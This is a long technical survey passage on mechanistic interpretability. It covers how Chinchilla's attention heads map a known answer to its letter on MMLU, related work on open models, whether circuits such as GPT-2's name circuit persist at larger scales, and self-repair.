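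The type of transcoder may also matter. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post, reports that cross-layer transcoders can learn features that skip steps of the real computation, and that the penalty on feature activity encourages this. It also gives preliminary evidence that the two types of transcoder sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. The project lasted one week and did not settle which description of the year task is better. Dunefsky and colleagues measured how well the model performs with their features in place, so their account of MLP 10 has the stronger support. Both re-analyses agree with the 2023 study that the start year moves to the last position and that features in later layers then make the years after it more likely, but they disagree on which units make up the comparison.

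## How a 70-billion-parameter model picks the answer letter

The name and year circuits were both found in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to find out whether the same methods work on Chinchilla, which has about 600 times as many parameters. They also thought that researchers had learned which components matter and where information flows, but less about what the information is. Researchers need to know that to predict what a circuit will do with new kinds of input.

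### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

The researchers used Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt consists of a sentence naming the subject, the question, four answers on separate lines labelled (A) to (D), and the text "Answer: (". The open bracket at the end makes the model put its probability on one token per letter instead of spreading it over several nearly identical ones.

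The model has to work out which answer is right and then output the letter in front of it. To measure these abilities separately, Lieberum and colleagues scored three models of the Chinchilla family in two ways, by the letter and by the text of the right answer. Each prompt contained five solved examples.

| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
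| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing scores 25 per cent. The 7-billion model scored 32 per cent by text but no better than chance by letter, which suggests that it had some knowledge it could not turn into a letter. Because 32 per cent is not far above chance, the researchers also built a task that requires no knowledge. The model is given a fragment such as "concent" and must pick the identical fragment from four options. Only the 70-billion model did better than chance. The smaller models' average loss (the negative log of the probability of the right letter) was the same as if they had given each letter 25 per cent, so they had learned that the answer must be A, B, C or D but could not tell which.

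Later work gives clearer evidence that naming the letter is a separate skill from knowing the answer. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" All the models they tested could name the colour, but some could not give the letter next to it. They also tested versions of Olmo 7B, an open model, saved at different stages of training. Its accuracy on these questions rose from near chance to nearly 100 per cent between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while some of the same versions still did badly on harder questions.

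Only the largest model that Lieberum and colleagues tested had this skill. They suspected this was because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is inherently hard. Newer models fit this explanation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that a Qwen-2.5 model with only half a billion parameters got every colour question right.

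The circuit study covers only the second step, from the right answer to its letter, and leaves out how Chinchilla retrieves the facts and decides which answer is right. It also uses only six MMLU topics on which the model does particularly well, because the researchers assumed the circuit would be easier to find there. The results therefore describe how the model works when it is mostly right, and may not explain its mistakes.

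### The 45 components with the largest direct effects

The researchers began with direct logit attribution on 128 prompts without solved examples, measuring each component's effect on the right letter relative to the average of all four. A few components had moderately large effects, and many had small ones. Out of 5,200 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 per cent of the summed positive direct effect.

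The 80 per cent is a share of the positive effect on the right letter's score, not of the model's performance, because the total leaves out components that lower that score. If the helpful components add 10 and the harmful ones subtract 4, the model ends up with 6, while components that carry 80 per cent of the positive effect contribute 8. The measure also leaves out every component that works through others. It is useful for listing candidates, but it isn't comparable with the 87 and 89.5 per cent for the GPT-2 circuits.

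Lieberum and colleagues measured total effects by patching the 45 components one at a time. The total effects matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. This may be because later layers reduce scores that are too high, but the researchers did not test this. Mixing activations from two prompts could also have distorted the result. Head 24.18 had a small direct effect but a very large total effect, so it must work mostly through other components.

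The total effects also varied greatly between prompts. For head 30.26 the median was zero, but the head clearly mattered on some prompts. When B was the right answer, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect, as if they made the model less likely to choose it. The researchers could not explain this but suspected that other components were compensating for the patch. They had considered removing components with low total effects from the list, but found these results too confusing to do so. The list may therefore include some components whose contributions later layers cancel.

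### Why patching all 45 together proves less than it seems to

The main test of the list used pairs of prompts with different correct answers. Lieberum and colleagues ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs from the second. They then checked how well the model predicted the second prompt's correct letter. This recovered most of the loss and accuracy on the six topics. They report the results separately for each letter rather than as a single percentage.

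This is a denoising test, which exaggerates the contribution of late components, as in the "Nobel Peace" example, so the result does not show that less than 1 per cent of the model does the whole task. In the extreme case, replacing only the final residual stream at the last position would recover all of the performance, because the logits depend on nothing else, but it would not explain how the model finds the letter.

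Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only what they call a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of components that separates everything before it from everything after it. A circuit has many possible cross-sections, and theirs lies near the end because they chose components by their direct effect on the output. The test shows that these components are enough to carry the answer to the output, but not that the components before them are unnecessary.

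The GPT-2 circuits had harder tests in this respect. Heads in the name circuit, for example, had to compute their outputs while the researchers replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages. The 45 Chinchilla components were not tested this way, because their outputs came from a normal run of the full model.

### From the answer's text to its letter

To find out what the 32 heads do, the researchers looked at where they attend from the last position. They multiplied each attention weight by the size of the value vector at that position, since a head copies little from a token with a small value vector, however much it attends to it. Most heads fell into four groups, with no sharp boundaries between them:

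- **Correct letter heads** attend to the label of the right answer. Head 40.62, which has the largest direct effect of all heads, is one of them.
- **Uniform heads** attend about equally to all four labels.
- **Single-letter heads** mostly attend to one particular label.
- **Amplification heads** attend to the last few tokens. They occur late in the model and may strengthen a signal that is already there.

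The correct letter heads could produce the right letter for any question. Most single-letter heads behave the same way whichever answer is right, so none of those could do the task alone, though several together might. The groups have exceptions. Nanda, a co-author of the study, mentions a head that attends to B only if B is correct.

The correct letter heads attend to the labels themselves. A transformer only passes information forward, and each label comes before its answer, so the vector at "B" can't contain anything about the text of answer B. The heads therefore need information from elsewhere about which label to choose. The model could instead have copied each letter forward to the end of its answer, then attended to the right answer and read the letter there.

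To find what directs the correct letter heads to the right label, Lieberum and colleagues path-patched from each component at the last position to those heads' queries and measured how much attention to the label changed. Six heads had the strongest effects, and 24.18 was the most consistent. Three of the six, 19.51, 24.18 and 26.20, attend to the last tokens of the right answer's text, and the researchers call them content gatherers. These heads sometimes divide their attention between several answers, perhaps because the model is uncertain. The other three, 26.32, 32.26 and 35.56, mostly attend to the last two tokens of the prompt and may clean up or strengthen what the content gatherers provide.

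Once a correct letter head attends to a label, it must raise the score of that letter. To see where the head gets the letter's identity, the researchers calculated what it would output if it gave all its attention to one label, using the label's vector from different layers. The effect on the letter's score grew steadily with depth and came mostly from many MLPs after layer 15. These MLPs did the same thing whichever answer was right. Their contributions differed between correct letter heads, so the heads don't all read the letter from the same part of the residual stream.

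The 13 MLPs in the list of 45 contribute directly at the last position, and most are highly specialised. A typical one strongly helps one or two letters when they are correct and does little for the others, or even harms them. Lieberum and colleagues did not study the neurons inside these MLPs, so it is unknown how the specialisation works.

The links in this account have very different levels of support:

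| Proposed link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Content gatherers tell the correct letter heads which label to attend to | path patching, with the strongest effect from 24.18 |
| MLPs strengthen the letter's identity at each label | calculation of what the heads would write, with no intervention |
| Correct letter heads raise the right letter's score | direct logit attribution and attention patterns |
| Amplification heads strengthen the result | attention patterns and late position only |
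| Content gatherers compare the question with each answer | speculation |

The researchers also considered a process of elimination. Each label comes before its own answer but after the earlier ones, so a head could score each label by the number of wrong answers before it, or give it zero if the right answer has already appeared. If C is right, the scores for A to D are 0, 1, 2 and 0, so C has the highest score. Head 30.45, which does not fit the four groups, may do something like this. A separate analysis of queries and keys suggests that the correct letter heads use a different mechanism.

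### Compressing the correct letter heads

A correct letter head compares a query at the last position with a key at each label. For 1,024 prompts, Lieberum and colleagues split each query q and key k into the average over all prompts and the deviation from it:

q = q_avg + q_dev and k = k_avg + k_dev

The match between them is then a sum of four terms:

q · k = q_avg · k_avg + q_dev · k_avg + q_avg · k_dev + q_dev · k_dev

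The first two terms are the same for all four labels, so they can't affect which label the head selects. The third would help if the right label's key were marked as correct, as elimination would require, because an unchanging query could then match it. The researchers found that only the fourth term identifies the right answer. The query must therefore change with the right answer, which fits the finding that the content gatherers influence it.

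The researchers then used singular value decomposition, a close relative of the principal component analysis in the year study. Three directions captured about 65 to 80 per cent of the variation in the 128-dimensional queries and keys, and 80 to 90 per cent of the variation in the values. Heads compressed to these directions had almost the same direct effect as the originals. Patching in the attention pattern from the compressed queries and keys worked as well as patching in the original pattern.

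For head 40.62, the keys form four tight clusters in this three-dimensional space, one for each label, roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron. When B is the right answer, the query points towards the cluster of keys for B. The queries are less clearly separated than the keys, and the researchers speculate that this reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer. For every correct letter head, the clusters of at least two letters overlap significantly in direction.

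The number three is not very remarkable, because if the four labels occur equally often, the average deviations of their keys add up to zero and so never need more than three dimensions. The same would be true of any code for telling four labels apart. It is more surprising that the heads lose so little when everything else is removed. The compression shows that the heads need only a small part of the information in each label's vector, but it doesn't show what that information means.

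### Testing the "Nth item" explanation

The clusters could represent the letters A to D or the first to fourth items in a list, which always go together in ordinary MMLU questions. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions represent "Nth item in a list" and tested this by changing the prompts. They kept the space they had found with normal questions and patched the attention of the correct-letter heads using queries and keys from the changed prompts.

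| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | little difference |
| No introductory sentence | little difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | recovers a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | the model does the task badly, and the heads do not seem to contribute |

The first two results show that the heads don't depend on the exact format. The result for random letters is harder to interpret because it falls between the results expected from two simple codes. A pure "Nth item" code would work as well with O, E, B and P as with A, B, C and D, while a code based only on the original letters should not work at all with random ones.

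This may be because the deviations of the keys and queries are shorter with random letters, though they mostly point in the same directions as before. Attention weights grow exponentially with the match between query and key, so they are very sensitive to length. For example, if the right label normally has a match of 4 and the others 0, it gets about 55 times as much weight as each of the others. If the query and the key both become half as long, the match falls to 1 and the ratio drops to less than 3. The head still gives the right label the most weight, but much of its attention goes to the wrong ones.

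The shorter vectors have at least two possible explanations. The space may contain two features, one for the item's place in the list and another for its letter, and random letters may activate only the first. Or there may be a single "Nth item" feature that responds more weakly to unusual lists because the model rarely saw them in training. The experiments do not rule out either explanation. A commenter on Nanda's summary of the study points out that if the second choice is always labeled B, training gives a model no reason to distinguish "look for B" from "look for the second choice". A model that used both would be at no disadvantage.

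The heads could also be attending to a fixed position in the text, such as the 110th token. The researchers mostly ruled this out by patching between prompts of different lengths, which still recovered the performance.

The test with numbers provides little evidence about the code, because the full model also did badly. The researchers had to change the labels from "(1)" to "1:", since "(1)" is a single token for the model, change the ending of the prompt, and count several versions of each number as correct. In a few examples examined more closely, the heads barely attended to the numbers, although the information they would have copied seemed intact. This suggests that the failure lies in where the heads attend. The test does rule out a code so general that it works for any list, but a fairer test would use a model that can answer numbered questions.

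### The mechanism as a short program

Lieberum and colleagues summarised a correct letter head as a short piece of pseudocode, a description in the form of a computer program. It has five steps:

1. For each position in the prompt, compute which item in the list it belongs to (the keys).
2. At the last position, compute the number of the right item (the query).
3. Find the position that matches this number best.
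4. Read which token is at that position (the value).
5. Raise the score of that token.

They warn that the names in this program are only approximately right. A list labelled V, X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3, 4 does not work as well as one labelled A to D, although the name "item number" suggests it would. The vectors are shorter for random letters and shorter still for numbers. The program also can't predict what happens with labels such as 1, 2, C, D, because that depends on the exact positions of the vectors relative to each other, which the program leaves out.

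The last two steps have similar problems. The compressed values work badly for labels other than A to D, which is unsurprising because they come from prompts with those four letters. The full heads may also be unable to raise the scores of some other letters.

Given these objections, the program is a reasonable summary of the head's role in the circuit, but predicting the model's behaviour on unusual inputs requires the actual vectors and matrices. The program also almost restates how any attention head works, with names added for the query, keys and values. The experiments only partly support those names.

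The results may not apply to other kinds of text either, since a head can have different functions in different contexts. However, the researchers found largely the same components when they analysed the synthetic task, which suggests that the mechanism isn't specific to MMLU. Both tasks still use the labels A to D, though.

### Letter selection in open models

Chinchilla is not publicly available, so later researchers studied open models. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on MMLU, on HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text) and on their colour questions. They moved the right answer to a different place in the list and patched the state at the last position from one version of the question into the other. In each model, one to three middle layers determined the choice, mainly through attention. In Olmo, a single head in layer 24 produced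 most of this effect. Later layers then raised the score of the chosen letter.

This agrees with the Chinchilla study's finding that a small number of attention heads account for much of how the model picks the answer letter. Some heads in the open models also favoured particular letters, like Chinchilla's single-letter heads. But the MLPs in Olmo raised the scores of all four letters about equally, while most of Chinchilla's important MLPs favoured one or two.

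Wiegreffe and colleagues also replaced A to D with random letters such as Q, Z, R and X. Olmo and Qwen then seemed to answer in two stages. In the middle layers, they gave some probability to A, B, C and D, although these letters were not in the prompt. They switched abruptly to the right letter at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. This may be because the models first represent the answer's position in the list, in a form closely tied to the usual letters, and then find the actual label. That would fit the mixed results for Chinchilla's "Nth item" code. The models did not go through the usual letters when the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, so those letters aren't a necessary intermediate step.

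Mueller and colleagues tested the two stages more directly in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They hypothesized that the model first computes the position of the right answer and then retrieves its label. Suppose one prompt has the labels A to D, and another has Q, Z, R, X with the third answer correct. Transferring only the position from the second prompt to the first should make the model answer "C", while transferring the label itself should make it answer "R".

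A study of Gemma and Llama used distributed alignment search, which is trained to find directions in the residual stream that produce the expected answers. On easy school science questions, transferring the position gave the expected answer in 88 per cent of cases for Gemma and 84 per cent for Llama, in the best layer. For the label, the figures were 94 and 99 per cent. This is stronger evidence for a separate representation of position than the Chinchilla study provided, because the two hypotheses predict different answers. A trained search can find directions that the model does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed in the name task. Here, though, transferring the whole vector without a search also worked in some layers.

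Other studies gave different results on where the important heads attend. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) searched 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for heads whose query at the last position best matches the key at the end of the right answer's line. All the models had such heads in their middle layers. In some models, a head's key at the label could also indicate the right answer, but less consistently.

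These heads resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers more than its correct letter heads. Their choices were often more accurate than the model's own output. On HellaSwag without solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.2 per cent of questions correctly, while its best head picked the right answer for 64 per cent. The researchers selected that head using a separate 5 per cent of the questions. The difference was smaller on MMLU, where the model scored 59.1 per cent and the head 62.5, and in Llama 3 70B the head did slightly worse than the model. A single model, even one that usually gives the right letter, can therefore identify the right answer internally and still output the wrong letter.

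When Tulchinskii and colleagues set the outputs of all such heads in Llama 3.1 8B to zero, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Patching had shown that the 45 components in Chinchilla were sufficient to carry the answer, and this experiment shows that Llama relies on its equivalent heads. Because the experiment used zero ablation, the size of the drop may exaggerate the heads' importance.

Labels still matter in some models. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) examines models that answer questions about images and identifies heads that attend to the option labels. The models were more accurate with sets of labels for which these heads' attention was more concentrated on one label, measured by the gap between the two largest attention weights. This is only a correlation, but it fits the observation that Chinchilla's heads barely attended to number labels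 and the model did badly with them.

### How a head recognises the right answer

Lieberum and colleagues did not find out how the content gatherers select which answer to attend to. They speculated that the query contains a compressed version of the question, which the head matches against each answer. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different mechanism for similar heads. It studies why Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B, OLMo-2 7B and Gemma-3 12B abandon a right answer after reading a persuasive but false passage.

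In each model, a few middle-layer heads, which the researchers call decision heads, had most of the effect. Like content gatherers, they attend to the ends of the answers. The vector at the end of each answer already identifies the option, and the heads copy this information to the last position. For Chinchilla's correct letter heads, Lieberum and colleagues had ruled out a similar solution, in which the model first carries each option's identity forward to its text. Decision heads may be compatible with the Chinchilla circuit if later heads use the copied information to find the letter, but that is an inference from different models.

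The outputs of a decision head form four clusters in a tetrahedron, much like the keys in Chinchilla. The similarity is partly superficial, because the clusters in Chinchilla show how a head finds a label and these show what a head copies.

To find out how the decision heads choose an option, Sun and colleagues approximated the match between query and key with a single direction for each:

match with option j ≈ (strength of the query) × (fixed number) × (routing value of option j)

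The first two factors are positive and the same for every option, so they determine how strongly the head favours the top-scoring option, but not which option that is. The routing value at the end of each answer determines the choice. The end of an answer can contain such a value because it comes after both the question and the answer's text, whereas the label comes before the text. On this account, the model rates each answer before the head compares them, so the query doesn't need to contain the question.

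The researchers tested this by changing the routing value in the key of one option at a time. Raising it made all four models choose that option more often, while changes in random directions had almost no effect. Most of the effect of head 17.24 in Llama comes from where it attends. Transferring only its attention pattern from a prompt without the persuasive passage to one with it raised the probability of the right answer by 42.1 percentage points, compared with 47.3 for transferring its whole output.

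These heads might only matter when a text tries to mislead the model, so Sun and colleagues also tested them on questions from a benchmark of social bias. The first version of each question lacks the information needed to answer it, so the right choice is "cannot be determined". The second version adds that information. They patched one head's output from the second version into the first, for 500 pairs per model. Head 17.24 in Llama switched the answer to the one supported by the added information in 44.6 per cent of pairs, and Gemma's strongest head did so in 47.4 per cent. Each had the largest effect of any head in its model. Qwen's strongest head switched only 6 per cent of answers. It substantially reduced the model's preference for "cannot be determined", but usually not by enough to change the answer.

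## Whether the same mechanisms appear in larger models

The title of the Chinchilla study asks whether circuit analysis scales. Scaling can mean that the methods still run on a large model and single out a manageable number of components, that a mechanism known from a small model also exists in the large one, or that researchers can explain as much of the large model's behaviour as of the small one's. A study that supports one of these claims often leaves the others open, so each needs its own evidence.

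### Running the tools on a large model

Few dispute that the standard techniques can be run on larger models. Nanda wrote in 2023 that they "basically continued to work" at 70 billion parameters, although the engineering was painful.

Computation is a more practical limit. Patching needs at least one run for each component or connection tested, so a larger model needs more runs, and each run takes longer. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for circuits in several models at many stages of training. Patching was too slow for this, so the paper used an approximation that scores every connection in a fixed number of passes, whatever the model's size. Even so, it did not find circuits for its two largest models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, because that would have taken too much computation.

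### The name circuit in GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. As in the small model, only a few heads had a direct effect on the output. But some of these heads did not attend to the names, so they probably do something other than copy a name. The researchers took this as a sign of more complex behaviour and left it for later work.

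Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, did a fuller analysis. GPT-2 medium preferred the right name in all 1,000 of their sentences, and they found that it used every component of the original circuit. Their account of the output heads differs slightly from that of Wang and colleagues, possibly because they concentrated on the most important heads at each stage and passed over some that Wang and colleagues noticed.

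Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium behaves differently from its counterparts in GPT-2 small, the negative name movers. Those heads attend mainly to "Mary" and lower the score of the right answer, while head 19.1 attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John", the wrong answer. This helps the model, and path patching showed that no other head contributes as much to the logit difference.

Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads in another family of models also lower the score of the wrong name. They explain that earlier components already predict both names strongly, and the heads then suppress the one that occurs more often. The same kind of head therefore hurts performance in GPT-2 small but improves it in these models, so the small model's circuit does not carry over unchanged.

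### Different sizes of Pythia

Pythia is a family of open models that share their training data and differ in size. Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in the versions from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. They studied the name task, the greater-than task, choosing "he" or "she" for a person named earlier, and choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

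Individual heads gained and lost functions during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was this model's main "successor head", a head that raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function towards the end of training, at the same time as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout these changes.

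To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the name circuit contributes. For the step from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, for example, they calculated

share of the step = (effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads) / (effect of ablating everything earlier that could influence the name movers).

The shares were generally above 50 per cent in all models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the last step, in which name movers and copy suppression heads act on the output, they were above 70 per cent. None of the shares changed suddenly when heads swapped roles. The circuits differed somewhat between sizes. Duplicate token heads, for instance, appear in the circuits of the larger models but not in that of the 160-million-parameter model.

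This is the best evidence that a mechanism from a small model persists in larger ones, but it concerns only the types of attention head and the order in which they act. Because the share is just above 50 per cent, other components could supply almost half of that step's effect. The researchers tracked the algorithm only for the name task, where it was best understood. For greater-than, they confirmed that the expected kinds of attention head appear in the circuits but did not examine how the MLPs compare the years, which is the main part of the mechanism in GPT-2 small.

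Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both the name task and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Only the greater-than correlation is significant at the 5 per cent level, because Pythia has just six sizes in this range and a correlation across six points has to exceed about 0.81. Larger models also have more heads and MLPs in total, so a circuit can gain components and still become a smaller share of the model.

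### Models with different training and design

These results might be specific to Pythia, since all Pythia models share their training data and much of their design. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which were trained on other data. OLMo 1B has a conventional design, while OLMoE uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for any one token. Xu selected groups of heads by where they attend, ablated each group, and measured how often the right name was still the most likely next token. The table shows the change in this rate in percentage points.

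| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group matters most in each model. Xu concludes that the method transfers between models but the circuit it identifies does not.

The ablations don't fully support this conclusion. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers did little damage because other heads compensated, and nobody concluded that the name movers play no part in the task. Pythia 1B shows signs of the same redundancy. Removing its name movers alone did no harm, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads caused a 53-point drop and reduced the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47.

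How important the heads appear also depends on the measure. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE hardly changed how often the right name came first, but it cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. By logit difference, the measure Wang and colleagues used, these heads are important in all three models. The evidence for OLMo's name movers is weaker than it looks in the table, since removing random heads from the same layers caused an average drop of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 8.8.

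Xu also reports that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in only 57 per cent of sentences, but Wang and colleagues measured 99.3 per cent on very similar sentences. The difference probably comes from how Xu ran GPT-2 small. The three larger models favoured the right name almost every time, so the problem may not affect them.

The models differed even more on greater-than. Removing the five heads that best fitted this task lowered performance by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo. But Xu removed only attention heads, and in GPT-2 small the MLPs do most of the comparison. The models could therefore find the start year in different ways but still compare years in the same way.

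*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives a reason to expect circuits to differ between models. The study trained a model with one layer, two attention heads and no MLPs on the name task alone, and the model learned to solve a fixed template perfectly. The task therefore requires far fewer than 26 heads. The study suggests that circuits in general-purpose models are more complex because those models learn many tasks at once. If so, the details of a circuit depend on what else the model has learned, and there is little reason to expect the same heads in two models trained on different text.

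### Seven billion parameters and above

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of a model's attention matters more than its size. He or she compares three Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, with three Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion. Every head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share them, a design called grouped query attention. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until the logit difference on the name task fell by 80 per cent. This took two to five heads in the Pythia models and one in each Qwen2.5 model.

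There are several reasons to doubt that these numbers describe circuits for the name task:

- The models barely prefer the right name in this experiment. The logit difference of 0.546 for the largest Pythia model makes the right name about 1.7 times as likely as the wrong one. Xu measured 4.00 in a much smaller Pythia model, which would make it about 55 times as likely.
- In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head is in the first layer, and ablating that layer also destroys more than 90 per cent of their accuracy on factual questions. One would expect this if the ablation damaged the processing of text in general. As a control, Venkatesh ablated random heads in the middle layers, which doesn't test this possibility.
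- Removing one set of shared values in Qwen affects six or seven heads at once, while removing one head's values in Pythia affects only that head. The counts may therefore not be comparable.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training, so attention design may not be the cause. The study doesn't sort heads into classes, so it can't show whether a 7-billion-parameter model has name movers or S-inhibition heads.

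*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) tested still larger models but did not look for individual heads. The six models were three sizes of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. Schiffman argues that a circuit may be an accident of one training run, and that researchers should look for what independently trained models have in common.

The method searches the residual stream for a "core", a small set of directions that the model needs for a task. The activations must vary along each direction from prompt to prompt, and the answer must be sensitive to changes along it. Schiffman puts the activations for all prompts into a matrix H and the gradients of the answer with respect to those activations into a matrix J. Singular value decomposition of H Jᵀ then ranks directions by how well they meet both conditions.

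For the name task, Schiffman used pairs of sentences that differ only in which name repeats. A core at the last token alone was enough to control the answer, but the models could still do the task without it. Schiffman therefore extracted a second core at the repeated name. Across the six models, the two cores together had 16 to 143 dimensions, or 1.6 to 4.8 per cent of the residual stream's width. In the results below, a score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the model always prefers the wrong name.

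| Intervention | Score across the six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only the two cores at these positions | above 0.99 |
| Reverse the signal in either core | below 0.07 |
| Remove both cores | 0.53 to 0.69 |

Schiffman also fitted a linear map that predicts the core at the last token from the core at the repeated name. When Schiffman swapped the signal at the repeated name, a map fitted to the same model predicted 77 per cent of the resulting change at the last token. A map fitted to another model predicted 60 per cent on average, once Schiffman had adjusted for differences in how the two models encode information.

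These results fit the mechanism in GPT-2 small, where early heads mark the repeat at the second "John" and the S-inhibition heads carry the signal to the final "to". The depths are also similar, with the first core between a quarter and half of the way through each model and the second about three quarters of the way through or later.

However, part of the result follows from the choice of sentences. If two sentences differ only in the second "John", any difference in the model's answers must start at that token and reach the last one, whatever the mechanism. The more informative findings are that so few dimensions are enough and that the map transfers between models. These findings suggest that the larger models represent the task in a similar way, but they don't show which heads carry the signal.

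Researchers have traced circuits through attention heads in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Schiffman overlooks this work in writing that the method has not generalised to models larger than GPT-2 medium. But neither Schiffman nor Venkatesh offers a circuit with the original classes of head for the name task in models above 7 billion parameters.

### Self-repair

The backup heads in the name circuit are an example of self-repair, in which later components make up for the removal of an earlier one. Researchers have since found self-repair in larger models and on ordinary text, so it is one of the findings that have generalized best.

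*The Hydra Effect* describes experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model with the same design as Chinchilla. The researchers gave it prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, one later attention layer then contributed more to the model's preferred answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs that had been lowering that answer's score also lowered it less, much as the negative heads in GPT-2 small do when the name movers are missing.

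Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers and used text from the whole training distribution, including a million tokens for Pythia 1B. They define self-repair as

self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Many late-layer heads showed self-repair in models of different sizes, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

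Some of this compensation doesn't involve any other head or MLP. The final rescaling divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so S falls to a new value S′ and the division amplifies everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

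Even a small change in S can matter, because the first term multiplies it by the whole logit. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30 per cent of self-repair.

Self-repair also occurs in models trained without dropout, which was already evidence against the dropout hypothesis of Wang and colleagues. The rescaling is further evidence against it, because it results from the model's design and can occur even if training didn't reward robustness. Dropout may still have made GPT-2 small more redundant. Testing this would require comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

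Self-repair also makes it harder to compare circuits across models. If removing a head does little damage, the head may be unimportant, or the rest of the model may have compensated for its loss. Because the amount of compensation differs between models and even between tokens, an ablation can make two models with similar mechanisms look different.

### How complete the explanations are

It is harder to say whether explanations become less complete as models grow, because studies of larger models rarely measure completeness. Tigges and colleagues decided in advance that their circuits had to be at least 80 per cent faithful, so their faithfulness scores can't be used to judge whether explanations get worse with size. They note that researchers seldom use Wang and colleagues' test of completeness because it is complex and resource-intensive.

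The explanation of Chinchilla's correct letter heads was clearly partial, since it worked much less well when the labels were random letters. Nanda guessed that mechanisms are "pretty messy at all scales" and did not blame this on the model's size. He became mildly more optimistic that researchers can learn what they need from small models, where experiments are much faster.

The name circuit gives this view some support, since it comes from a small model and yet is also incomplete by the criteria of the paper that described it. But the Chinchilla study can't test Nanda's guess directly, because the smaller Chinchilla models could not pick the right letter and so had no mechanism to compare with the large model's. A proper test would require equally detailed explanations of one behaviour in a small model and a large one.

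Small models are also of limited use for studying abilities that only large models have. On the four tasks that Tigges and colleagues chose, every Pythia model except the smallest reached about the same performance by the end of training. They warn that more complex tasks may allow more varied algorithms, in which case the similarities they found may disappear.

### The choice of tasks

A method can also work on one kind of behaviour and fail on others. The researchers who found the name circuit called their approach "streetlight interpretability" because they studied behaviour they could already see clearly. They chose tasks on which they expected to succeed, and acknowledged that this favours behaviours that are easy to interpret. They wrote that the name task is probably not representative of how hard interpretability is in general.

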